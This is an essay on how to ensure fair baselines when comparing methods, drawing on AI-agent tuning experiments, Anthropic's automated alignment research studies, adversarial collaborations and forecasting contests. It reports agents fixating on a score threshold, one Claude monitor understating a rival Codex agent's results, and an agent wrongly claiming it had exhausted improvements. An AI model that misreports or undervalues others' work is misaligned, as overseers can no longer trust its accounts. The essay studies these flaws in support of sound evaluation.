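Prime Intellect's agents had much more computing power. For two weeks in spring 2026, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 worked on the step-count benchmark from the Muon dispute. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the human record. The company found the agents very good at sweeping hyperparameters and combining published methods, which are the skills a baseline advocate mostly needs. When the company required original ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

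The agents also made mistakes that would leave a baseline undertuned. As in the Shampoo example, they sometimes gave up on an unfamiliar optimizer without retuning its learning rate. Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished coming down. Loss often falls quickly during that last phase, so a configuration can look worse halfway through and still finish ahead. Agents also kept adding components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. One thorough round of removing components and retuning saved about 20 steps.

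At first, the agents treated beating 3,500 steps as the goal, although their instructions told them to keep improving on each new record, and staff had to explain this again. The agents behaved much as if they had been offered a prize for crossing a threshold. A judge who wants the best possible baseline should probably avoid mentioning a score to beat.

Longer searches can also make the result worse. In a three-day run on forecasting forest carbon, Zhong and colleagues' Codex agent combined predictions from dozens of models and cut its validation error by 37%, but its error on the held-out test was 25% above the baseline's. This looks like severe overtuning, but the paper's table lists the validation score for an ensemble and the test score for a single model, so the two may not be directly comparable.

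Prime Intellect also noticed that Claude undervalued Codex's results. Claude wrongly said that Codex had never repeated its experiments with several seeds, because it had overlooked files whose names followed a different pattern. A Claude agent that monitored progress listed Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had reached 2,949. Codex had not formally saved the 2,949-step run to the project's history, but the monitor included unsaved runs by Claude in the same answer. The company labels these comparisons "mostly vibe" and asks readers to take them lightly. They are anecdotes, and there was no matching test of how Codex judged Claude.

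An advocate that overrates its own work might submit its own configuration when a published one is better. To guard against this, the judge can also run the published configurations and use the best of them if it beats the advocate's entry on validation data.

### What explicit instructions change

Telling an agent to tune more carefully may not help much. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) found that agents often neglected tuning even with plenty of computing budget left. The researchers told two agents, AIDE and ML-Master, to start with strong defaults, run tests that used little compute to find the settings that mattered, and then tune those one or two at a time. Both agents used GPT-5-mini and had two hours for each of nine prediction tasks, with ten runs per task.

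AIDE's average score improved on seven of the nine tasks, but most of that improvement probably had little to do with tuning. On the task with the largest gain, the average rose by 0.384. Without the instructions, four of the ten runs had produced no valid result, and the other six averaged 0.969. Counting the four failures as zeros would lower the average by

0.4 × 0.969 = 0.388,

which accounts for the whole gain. On the task with the next largest gain, three runs had failed and the rest averaged 0.727, so the same calculation gives 0.218, exactly the reported improvement. The instructions seem to have helped AIDE to finish its runs. Only on two tasks, predicting wine quality and the fate of fictional spaceship passengers, does a gain of roughly 0.03 remain after this correction.

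ML-Master barely improved, and some versions of the intervention made it worse. Its original prompt already included instructions to tune. The new instructions also steered it towards search functions that were incompatible with other installed software, and in one run it hit the same error 12 times in a row. Au and colleagues had more success with a shared list of known errors and fixes, which eliminated all 17 of AIDE's failed runs. A judge would help an advocate more by giving it a search tool that works in the contest's software than by giving it more advice about tuning.

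### Why an advocate can't certify the best configuration

When an advocate finds a configuration that scores 76, the judge learns that the baseline can reach at least 76. The judge doesn't learn that it can't reach 77. Let *B* be the baseline's best possible score, *b* the score the advocate found and *m* the score of the proposer's entry. If the final test is accurate, *b* can't be higher than *B*, and so

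*m* − *B* ≤ *m* − *b*.

The proposer's entry could therefore beat the baseline's best configuration by at most the measured margin. If *m* is 80 and *b* is 76, the real lead is at most four points and could be negative. A win for the baseline is more conclusive because it proves that the old method can beat the proposer's entry, although the proposer may also have missed a better configuration.

To be sure of finding the best configuration, the advocate would have to try every one. Five values for each of the 14 settings in autoresearch give about 6.1 billion configurations. At five minutes each, testing them all on one GPU would take about 58,000 years, and the best configuration might still lie between the tested values.

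A search that has stopped improving may not have found the best configuration either. Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful progress after about 300 trials, yet separate runs of CMA-ES ended at quite different scores. Agents can also be wrong about when they are finished. Late in Prime Intellect's first round, Claude recorded "every marginal lever exhausted" and soon stopped. Its best result from that round was 3,100 steps, but it later reached 3,040 and then 2,930, partly by using methods others had published in the meantime.

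### Testing an advocate

A judge can't measure an advocate's shortfall exactly, but some checks that take little compute would reveal a large one. The simplest is to run TPE or another standard search on the baseline's permitted settings, with the same budget as the advocate, and use whichever of the two configurations does better on validation data. In the autoresearch experiment, this would have replaced the timid agent's 0.9904 with TPE's 0.9768. The judge could also reward the advocate only for improving on the standard search. The method under test should get the same automatic search, because otherwise the baseline would have an extra tuning budget.

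Another check is to appoint several advocates who can't see each other's work. On PFDelta, Claude Opus 4.6 found a much better training objective in two of four runs. If each of four advocates independently had an even chance of finding one, all four would miss it one time in 16. The judge would enter the configuration with the best validation score and retest it on held-out data, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

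But copies of the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. The three runs of the conservative autoresearch agent had a standard deviation of only 0.0002, yet they averaged 0.0165 worse than the best method in the study. If advocates' results differ by more than noise can explain, at least one advocate has missed the best configuration. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have found it, especially when they share a model and a prompt. A group that includes different models, a standard algorithm and a human specialist would be less likely to all miss the same configurations.

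The judge could also plant a good configuration and see whether the advocate finds it. The judge would first run a very large search in private, then reset the baseline to weaker settings and give the advocate an ordinary budget. The result is the share of the known improvement that the advocate recovers:

recovery = (advocate's score − starting score) / (planted score − starting score).

If the baseline starts at 70, the planted configuration scores 76 and the advocate reaches 74, the recovery is 4/6, or 67%. Recovery can exceed 100% because the planted configuration may not be the best one.

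An advocate might remember a published configuration instead of finding it. Brunzema and colleagues had this problem with their test functions, whose best values are well known. LLAMBO and Sara could solve some of them in one attempt until the researchers renamed the settings and moved the best values. In a tuning test, hiding a name such as "learning rate" would also remove knowledge that a good advocate should use. A judge could instead keep the real names and change the dataset or model size, so that the published settings are no longer the best.

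Smaller versions of this test could show what an advocate tends to neglect. The judge might set just one value badly and see whether the advocate corrects it. An example is AdamW's learning rate for the token tables, which accounted for most of Muon's missed improvement. These tests should look like ordinary contests so that the advocate can't save its best work for them.

A judge could also use the results to estimate how far a real margin is inflated. If an advocate usually recovers about 80% of planted improvements and raises a real baseline from 70 to 76, the full improvement might be nearer 7.5 points. The baseline's best score would then be about 77.5, and a method that scored 80 would lead by 2.5 points instead of 4. The estimate is rough, because a real baseline may be easier or harder to tune than the planted ones.

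## Human researchers as the opposing side in automated alignment studies

A judge who doesn't trust an AI agent to tune the baseline could appoint a person instead. Two 2026 studies from Anthropic come close to testing how well a person would do. In both, AI agents worked on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents searched for better ways to train a model, and the researchers compared the results with work by people.

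### A week of tuning against 800 agent-hours

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how much a strong model can learn from a weaker one. The set-up stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A teacher model with 0.5 billion weights judged which of two chat replies was better, and a student model with 4 billion weights had to learn the task from those imperfect judgements. The researchers scored each training method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

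PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is what the student scores after training on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One of these trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher was confident about. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97. In the example above, that improvement would raise the student's score from 64.6 to 79.4. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model fees and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

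The agents started with the code for the researchers' baselines and could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concede that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, so the score of 0.97 may partly reflect selecting methods that happened to suit that data. Results on other data are a better guide. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, changing only the hyperparameters. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics. It scored 0.47 on checking code, which was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code.

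A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a gain of only 0.5 points, within the noise. The summary describes the method used in that trial as the agents' most effective, but the full study identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that they read Sonnet's preferences too crudely, since they tried only one way of reading them.

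The human researchers tuned four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The study therefore measures the margin between new methods and tuned old ones. The technology site The Decoder headlined its account *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, but the result is much weaker evidence of whether agents or people are better at research, because the people did not have the same freedom to invent.

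The agents' margin over the human-tuned baseline, 0.97 − 0.23 = 0.74, is large, and seven days is more tuning than many baselines get. But the people who tuned the baseline belonged to the team that built the agents, and the paper's main result was that the agents won. This is the usual arrangement, in which the team proposing a method also tunes the baseline. Only a very large shortfall in tuning could explain a gap of 0.74, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

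### Thirty ideas that nobody could revise

Chen, Wen and Kirchner recruited people from outside the team for the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again.

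A method's score on each of three to five benchmarks is the fraction it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Its overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method must improve the model's result on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that clearly damages the model's general abilities is disqualified, regardless of its score.

The human side consisted of 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven failures. Each idea was a written plan that gave the training objective and how to produce the data. Chen and colleagues implemented each plan, trained the model with three random seeds and scored the result. The researchers had no chance to revise their plans.

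On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not iterate, and they call the human ideas "one-shot" in their list of contributions. They add that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. They also say their recruits may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop an idea.

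The humans contributed about four ideas per failure, compared with 150 methods from the agents. In the earlier example of scores spread evenly between 60 and 80, the best of four averages 76 and the best of 150 averages 79.9, so the agents would win by almost four points on average even if both sides' ideas were equally good.

The lack of iteration probably mattered more. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the test of general abilities scored above zero. An author who saw that result would have had an obvious next step, such as training more gently. The best human plan for reducing deception included a step for moving the trained model's weights part of the way back towards the original if it failed the ability test. Its author also described the suggested hyperparameters as starting values to tune.

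The agents' winning method against deception used the same core mechanism as the human researchers' plan. Both train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly, and they differ mainly in refinements. Like an under-tuned baseline, the human plan may have performed far below its potential because nobody refined it.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. They conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The human ideas also seem to have been good starting points once agents could iterate on them, though the evidence for this is limited because the agents could abandon an idea after giving it a fair try.

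### Separate people, but not opponents

According to the August study's appendix, Surge AI, a company that supplies human data and expertise, recruited the researchers from a pool it had already screened. Each researcher chose the failure they felt most confident about and contributed one to three ideas. A second expert checked every submission for soundness and clarity before it was accepted. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, and the appendix mentions no bonus for ideas that beat the agents, so their pay apparently did not depend on how well their ideas performed.

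| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the human side's work | Two of the authors | 28 recruited researchers, with the authors running their plans |
| Human budget | Seven days | Up to eight hours per idea |
| Agents' budget | 800 hours | Up to 240 hours per failure |
| Could people test and revise? | Yes, before the agents began | No |
| Did people gain if their side won? | No reward described | No reward described |
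| Could people answer the agents' result? | No second round described | No |

Both studies tested whether agents could make progress on a measurable problem, and the human results gave a sense of scale. That purpose didn't require human adversaries, and neither study set out to create them, so neither shows how far a motivated human opponent could narrow the margin. The people in the April study could tune but had no reason to want the old methods to win, while those in the August study may have hoped their ideas would do well but had no way to act on a bad score.

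The agents went last in both Anthropic studies, so the human researchers had no chance to respond as Anil did in the Muon dispute. Showing the August researchers their scores and paying them for one more day of work, with a bonus for each point gained, would have been a cheap improvement. For 28 people, the extra day would have cost about $34,000 at the study's hourly rate, plus the bonuses.

### The time limit can decide the winner

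The time each side gets matters as much as whether it can reply. In RE-Bench, a 2024 test from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, agents and human experts worked on the same seven research-engineering problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored about twice as high as the agents at 32 hours, spread over separate attempts. The agents made the easy gains quickly and then stalled, while the experts started more slowly and kept improving.

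A researcher could have reported either side as the winner by choosing where to stop. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the same reversal in tests of agents from 2024 and 2025. It also reports results from PaperBench, a benchmark that involves replicating machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent tested in early 2025 scored 27% on a set of tasks where people scored 41%.

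The August study gave people eight hours per idea and agents up to 48 hours of clock time. If the pattern in RE-Bench still held, the eight-hour limit would have stopped people just as their advantage began to grow. But the agents in RE-Bench are two years old, and newer ones, such as Prime Intellect's, can work productively for much longer.

As of 2026, how well AI agents do research seems to depend more on the kind of work than on the hours they are given. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. The agents completed all the engineering, but they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent. More time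 would probably have helped little, because the agents didn't recognize that their work was unfinished.

METR's latest results show a similar divide. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that agents are still improving quickly at work a computer can check but lag behind at work requiring judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

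Even with a checkable score, agents do not always match human researchers. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that humans had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

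This looks hard to reconcile with the April study, where agents went from 0.23 to 0.97. The tasks differ, and some problems have more easy gains left. But the human side was also much stronger in Epoch's test, where the agents were compared with a finished research paper rather than with older methods that people had tuned for a week. Kirgis and colleagues make a related point, describing the April result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison".

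Agents now do well at most of the work of tuning a baseline, because every trial returns a score and the methods already exist. A human advocate is more likely to help when the score doesn't indicate what is wrong, for example when the problem involves a bug in the baseline's code or a safeguard that only its developers know about.

### What a matched human opponent would cost

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees alone, compared with $150 for a person. The April figure of $22 an hour also includes the cost of training models. Five agents working for 48 hours make 240 agent-hours, so matching that effort with people on one failure in the August study would take 240 person-hours.

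| | Agent-hours | Agents' cost | Same hours from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April study | 800 | $18,000, including training | $120,000, before training |
| August study, one failure | Up to 240 | $960, before training | $36,000, before training |
| August study, seven failures | Up to 1,680 | $6,720, before training | $252,000, before training |

The human researchers in the August study had at most 30 × 8 = 240 hours in total, as much as the agents had for a single failure. Matching the agents' number of attempts would cost even more than matching their hours. At eight hours per plan, 150 human plans for one failure would take 1,200 hours and cost $180,000, not including any revisions made after seeing a score.

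Calendar time is as much of an obstacle. One person working 40 hours a week would need 20 weeks to work the 800 hours that the agents worked in five days. Nine people could do it in just over two weeks, but they would have to divide the work and keep each other informed, which the agents did through a shared forum.

The comparison looks different if it is based on equal spending instead. The two sides were roughly even in April if the two authors worked eight-hour days. Their seven days would then come to 112 hours, or $16,800 at the August rate, compared with $18,000 spent on the agents. The human figure leaves out computing, however, and the authors may have worked longer days. In August, the human side got the larger sum for labour, up to $36,000 against $6,720 in model fees.

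A judge needs the two shortfalls to be similar, and equal hours or money matter only if they help achieve that. An expert who already knows which setting to change may need only an afternoon to make the shortfalls similar. A human advocate also doesn't have to run every trial personally, and can choose the ranges, leave standard search software running overnight and look at the failures in the morning.

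AI help makes the person faster too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, with help from one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. At $150 an hour, the labour cost of the same result would fall from $1,200 to about $660. Everyone in the pilot had AI help, so it didn't measure how much faster they were than people working alone. Once an agent is doing most of the tuning, the judge has to ask again whether that agent finds good configurations.

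### Whether people can keep pace

A human advocate doesn't have to keep up with the agents producing new methods, because one well-tuned baseline can be used in many comparisons. Suppose a developer paid people $36,000 to tune the baseline for one alignment failure and then tested 150 methods against it. The human work would add $240 to the cost of each test.

The saving disappears if each new record becomes the next baseline. The agents in April went from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days, so a person who spent a week on each baseline would still have been working on the first when the agents stopped. A day of expert attention for each of a thousand candidate methods would also cost $1.2 million, most of it wasted on ideas that a quick automatic check would have eliminated.

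People are therefore more practical at the end of a search than during it. Agents or standard search software could keep the baseline reasonably well tuned while the ideas are changing, and a human specialist could take over the tuning for the few methods that a developer intends to publish or use. A specialist's day at $150 an hour costs $1,200, about 7% of what the April agents cost. But the August rate paid for researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Someone who knows a baseline as well as Anil knew Shampoo may cost far more, or may agree to do the work only when their own method is losing.

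## Committed rivals and assigned critics: adversarial collaboration, forecasting contests and red teams

A researcher whose method loses a comparison may voluntarily tune it, as Anil did for Shampoo, but usually only after the comparison has been published. By then each side has a result to defend, and they argue about the rules as well. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together before it is run, record what each outcome would mean, and may ask a neutral colleague to collect the data.

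### Kahneman, Hertwig and the bank teller

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, used this method on a dispute about a famous puzzle. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who joined anti-nuclear protests as a student. Most people then rate it more probable that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. That breaks a rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

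P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller).

Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect. Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the puzzle with Amos Tversky, thought that people judged probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" misled people. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means everyone in either group, and a reader could take "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way. In an earlier experiment in Munich, Hertwig had asked students about 1,000 women who fitted Linda's description. On average, they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". The effect disappeared with the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", for which the average estimate was 125.

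Kahneman accepted that the word "and" could be ambiguous but didn't believe this explained his results. The two agreed to test another phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that it would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Both expected the effect to disappear if "who are" replaced "and are". Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data.

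Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. In the first experiment, they also judged an unrelated occupation, called a filler item. Each rival could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig's removed the filler, while Kahneman's used five fillers and had participants rank all the descriptions before estimating numbers.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (Hertwig's, no filler) | Experiment 3 (Kahneman's, five fillers) |
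|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman's prediction about "and are" held in the first experiment, but the effect also appeared with "who are", which neither man had expected. Each man's prediction about "and are" then held in the follow-up he had proposed. If the arbiter had allowed only one of them a follow-up, the result would have looked clearer but been more misleading.

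The rivals agreed that a filler item makes people compare descriptions and that comparing makes the conjunction effect more likely, but they still disagreed about why. Hertwig argued that a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers, and that ambiguity might still matter in subtler ways. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had ruled ambiguity out. He explained the second by saying that people who see a single item read it more analytically, though he admitted he had thought of this only after seeing the data. The researchers did not ask participants in any of the three experiments how they had understood "and".

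A 2021 replication and extension of the study by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, favours Kahneman on ambiguity. According to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, they found the effect for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation. They found no effect for James, a second character in the original study, so FORRT lists the outcome as mixed.

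Mellers and two colleagues published eight suggestions that they thought would have made their collaboration easier. They suggested that the arbiter should record both sides' predictions and how each side plans to interpret unwelcome results, because people misremember these. The arbiter should also control the data and be free to publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. Both sides should accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and everyone should work to deadlines because delays cause conflict. The three had presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke had earlier done something similar with two researchers who disagreed, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

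### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have since tried adversarial collaboration on a much larger scale. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of how the brain produces experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, with a large role for the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself as a whole, and places the relevant network mainly towards the back of the brain.

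Proponents of both theories helped write the predictions, the pass and fail criteria and the interpretation of each outcome. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results appeared. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

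The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for rare targets. The team scanned blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. For the blood-flow and magnetic data, the team used a third of the sample to settle its methods of analysis, then applied them to the remaining two-thirds, much as a judge separates validation data from the final test.

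| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | At the back. The data agreed. | In the prefrontal cortex too. The data agreed for the kind of image, but mostly not for its orientation. |
| How does the representation last? | Through continuous activity at the back. The data met the agreed criteria, but orientation did not persist. | Through one burst when the image appears and another when it disappears. The second burst was missing. |
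| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts. Any synchrony was brief. | Specialized visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly. The agreed measure did not show this, but a different one did. |

Weak equipment is unlikely to explain why the second burst predicted by workspace theory did not appear. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, although many responded strongly when the image appeared. The same analysis found the pair in ten electrodes elsewhere, mostly in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern where it existed. Planting a good configuration similarly tests whether a baseline advocate can find one when it exists.

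Integrated information theory's failure on synchrony is less certain, because only 12 electrodes sampled the early visual areas involved, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory's success on duration was also narrow, since 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was visible.

The criteria were also lenient: a theory could avoid failure on duration if the predicted pattern appeared for any one feature of the image. Ferrante and colleagues also found that their agreed measure of synchrony, chosen because it suited both theories' mechanisms, was sensitive to noise. They then tried another measure, and the results favoured workspace theory. Trying it was reasonable, but the rivals had not agreed on it as the deciding test.

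The consortium named no winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Each camp published its own interpretation alongside the results, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on measuring consciousness, notes that workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out related experiments on monkeys and mice, for which workspace theory makes no strong prediction about the moment an image disappears. The lack of a strong prediction could be a retreat from one that failed, or it could reflect a different experiment planned separately. Ferrante and colleagues conceded from the start that a theorist could keep the core of a theory and revise its account of the brain.

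The New York Times (2025) reported that the collaboration, which researchers had begun planning in 2018, also fell into the kind of conflict they had hoped to avoid. In 2023, after the first results became public, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody had agreed how to combine the results. One theory failed mainly on synchrony and the other mainly on the second burst, so readers will prefer different theories depending on which failure they think matters more. Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal way to combine evidence that accounts for how central each prediction is and how reliable each measurement is. Another consortium, Intrepid, is trying to provide one. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes its plan to register the theorists'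 predictions and compare the theories by Bayesian analysis, which generally favours the theory under which the observed results were more probable. This requires someone to translate each theory into probabilities, and the theory's supporters can dispute that translation.

### Forecasters who ran their own methods

Forecasting contests avoid much of this trouble because predictions can be checked against what actually happens. In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared methods for predicting series of numbers such as sales or economic output. They found that complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. Critics objected, much as Anil did about Shampoo, that the pair had applied the complex methods badly.

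Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, answered critics of an earlier study with a contest that became known as the M-Competition. One person had run every method in the earlier study, but in the contest experts ran them, including some who had invented the methods they were testing. The contest compared 24 methods on 1,001 series, up from 111 series in the earlier study. The organizers held back the end of each series and scored how well each method, fitted to the rest, forecast it.

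The methods needed very different amounts of work. Box-Jenkins, the best-known complex method, requires an analyst to study each series, choose a model for it and check the fit. This took more than an hour per series, so the organizers allowed a sample of 111 of the 1,001 series for Box-Jenkins and two other methods. Bayesian forecasting took about five minutes per series, or some 83 hours in total. A computer ran all the remaining methods without human help.

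The organizers took care with the simple methods as well. Exponential smoothing predicts from an average of past values that gives recent ones the most weight. For most versions, a program chose the settings that best fitted the earlier data, in some cases by searching every combination on a grid. The organizers also calculated starting values by running the forecasts backwards, so that poor starting values wouldn't put these methods at a disadvantage.

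Complex methods still had no general advantage. The paper's main benchmark was a simple form of exponential smoothing, applied after removing seasonal patterns. On the 111 series, Box-Jenkins ranked an average of 0.09 places behind it, less than the 0.36 needed for statistical significance. Averaging the forecasts of several methods did better overall than the individual methods it combined. The finding about complex methods is more convincing than it was in 1979 because the experts took part, so a critic could no longer attribute it to an outsider's clumsiness with Box-Jenkins.

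The organizers' choices still affected the ranking. Makridakis and colleagues used five measures of accuracy, and some methods did considerably better on one measure than on another. The results for Robert Carbone's AEP, a relatively complex adaptive method, show that the mix of data also mattered.

| Type of series | Number of series | Forecasts per series | AEP's average lead over simple smoothing, in places |
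|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 181 | 6 | 1.10 |
| Quarterly | 203 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Monthly | 617 | 18 | −0.25 |

Counting every forecast equally gives

(1,086 × 1.10 + 1,624 × 0.30 − 11,106 × 0.25) / 13,816 = −0.08,

which matches the overall figure in the paper and puts AEP slightly behind. Monthly series supply 80% of the forecasts. If every series counted equally instead, AEP would be slightly ahead, by 0.11 places. The difference is small in both cases, but the rule for averaging determines who leads. A judge who tests a baseline on several tasks has to fix such a rule before seeing any scores.

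Armstrong and Lusk (1983), introducing the *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, observed that the original paper contained little interpretation, partly to avoid bias but mainly because consensus was hard to reach. They therefore invited open peer review of the results. Unlike the Cogitate consortium, the forecasters could accept the scores while disagreeing about what they meant.

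Simple methods gradually lost their lead in later M-competitions. In M3, published in 2000 and based on 3,003 series, complex methods again did not reliably beat simple ones. In M4, in 2018, the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, while entries that relied on machine learning alone did poorly. By M5, in 2020, which used Walmart sales data, machine-learning methods took the top places. Each contest compared methods as people could run them at the time, on the kind of data the organizers had chosen, so the success of simple methods in 1982 did not mean they would stay ahead.

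Nobody in 1982 was assigned to make simple smoothing win. It did well anyway, perhaps because it has only one main setting and a program can search its whole range. A modern optimizer with eight interacting settings would lose much more performance without someone assigned to tune it well.

### Attacks and defences from different teams

A 2017 machine-learning contest put different people in charge of attacking image classifiers and defending them. The attacks change a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but they can cause a classifier to make mistakes. Researchers had proposed many defences, but they usually chose and ran the test attacks themselves. A weak attack, or a strong one tuned badly, would make a defence look better than it was. Researchers who tune the baseline for comparison with their own method have the same conflict of interest.

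In the competition on adversarial attacks and defences at the NIPS machine-learning conference, teams submitted attacks and defences as separate programs, and the organizers ran the attacks against the defences. Attackers therefore had a reason to find weaknesses that a defence's author had missed, and defenders had to prepare for attacks they had not chosen.

The arithmetic resembles that of the measured margin. Suppose the worst possible attack within the rules would cut a classifier's accuracy to 40%. The author's own attack cuts it only to 90%, and a rival's cuts it to 60%. The author's test then overstates the defence by 50 points and the rival's by 20:

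measured accuracy = worst-case accuracy + attack's shortfall.

A motivated attacker reduces the error but can't prove that no better attack exists, just as a baseline advocate can't prove that no better configuration exists.

The contest scored defences on their results across all the submitted attacks, so a defence could gain points by resisting many weak ones. This scoring is sensible for ranking entries, but it measures worst-case robustness less well. Averaging the scores of several baseline advocates would similarly inflate a new method's margin over the baseline, because the weaker advocates would lower the average.

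### People assigned to object

Kahneman, Hertwig and the inventors in the M-Competition all had positions of their own, but organizations more often assign someone to object. A red team attacks its own side's plans or systems to find weaknesses. For example, a company may hire people to break into its network, and AI companies ask testers to provoke harmful answers from their models. A devil's advocate has the narrower role of arguing against whatever the group seems likely to decide.

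*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth's account of her own research, traces the devil's advocate to the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had an official argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church dropped the traditional position in 1983, but later heard Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, argue against making her a saint. Hitchens believed his argument, but the Church decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still improved the scrutiny of the evidence, though there was no measurable outcome to show whether he did.

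Nemeth's experiments tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. In the first, four people at partitioned computers discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. Participants all favoured a low sum. The other members' messages came from a script, and in some groups one of those members argued for a high sum. Participants learned either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical, but people who faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides more evenly, while those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the view they already held.

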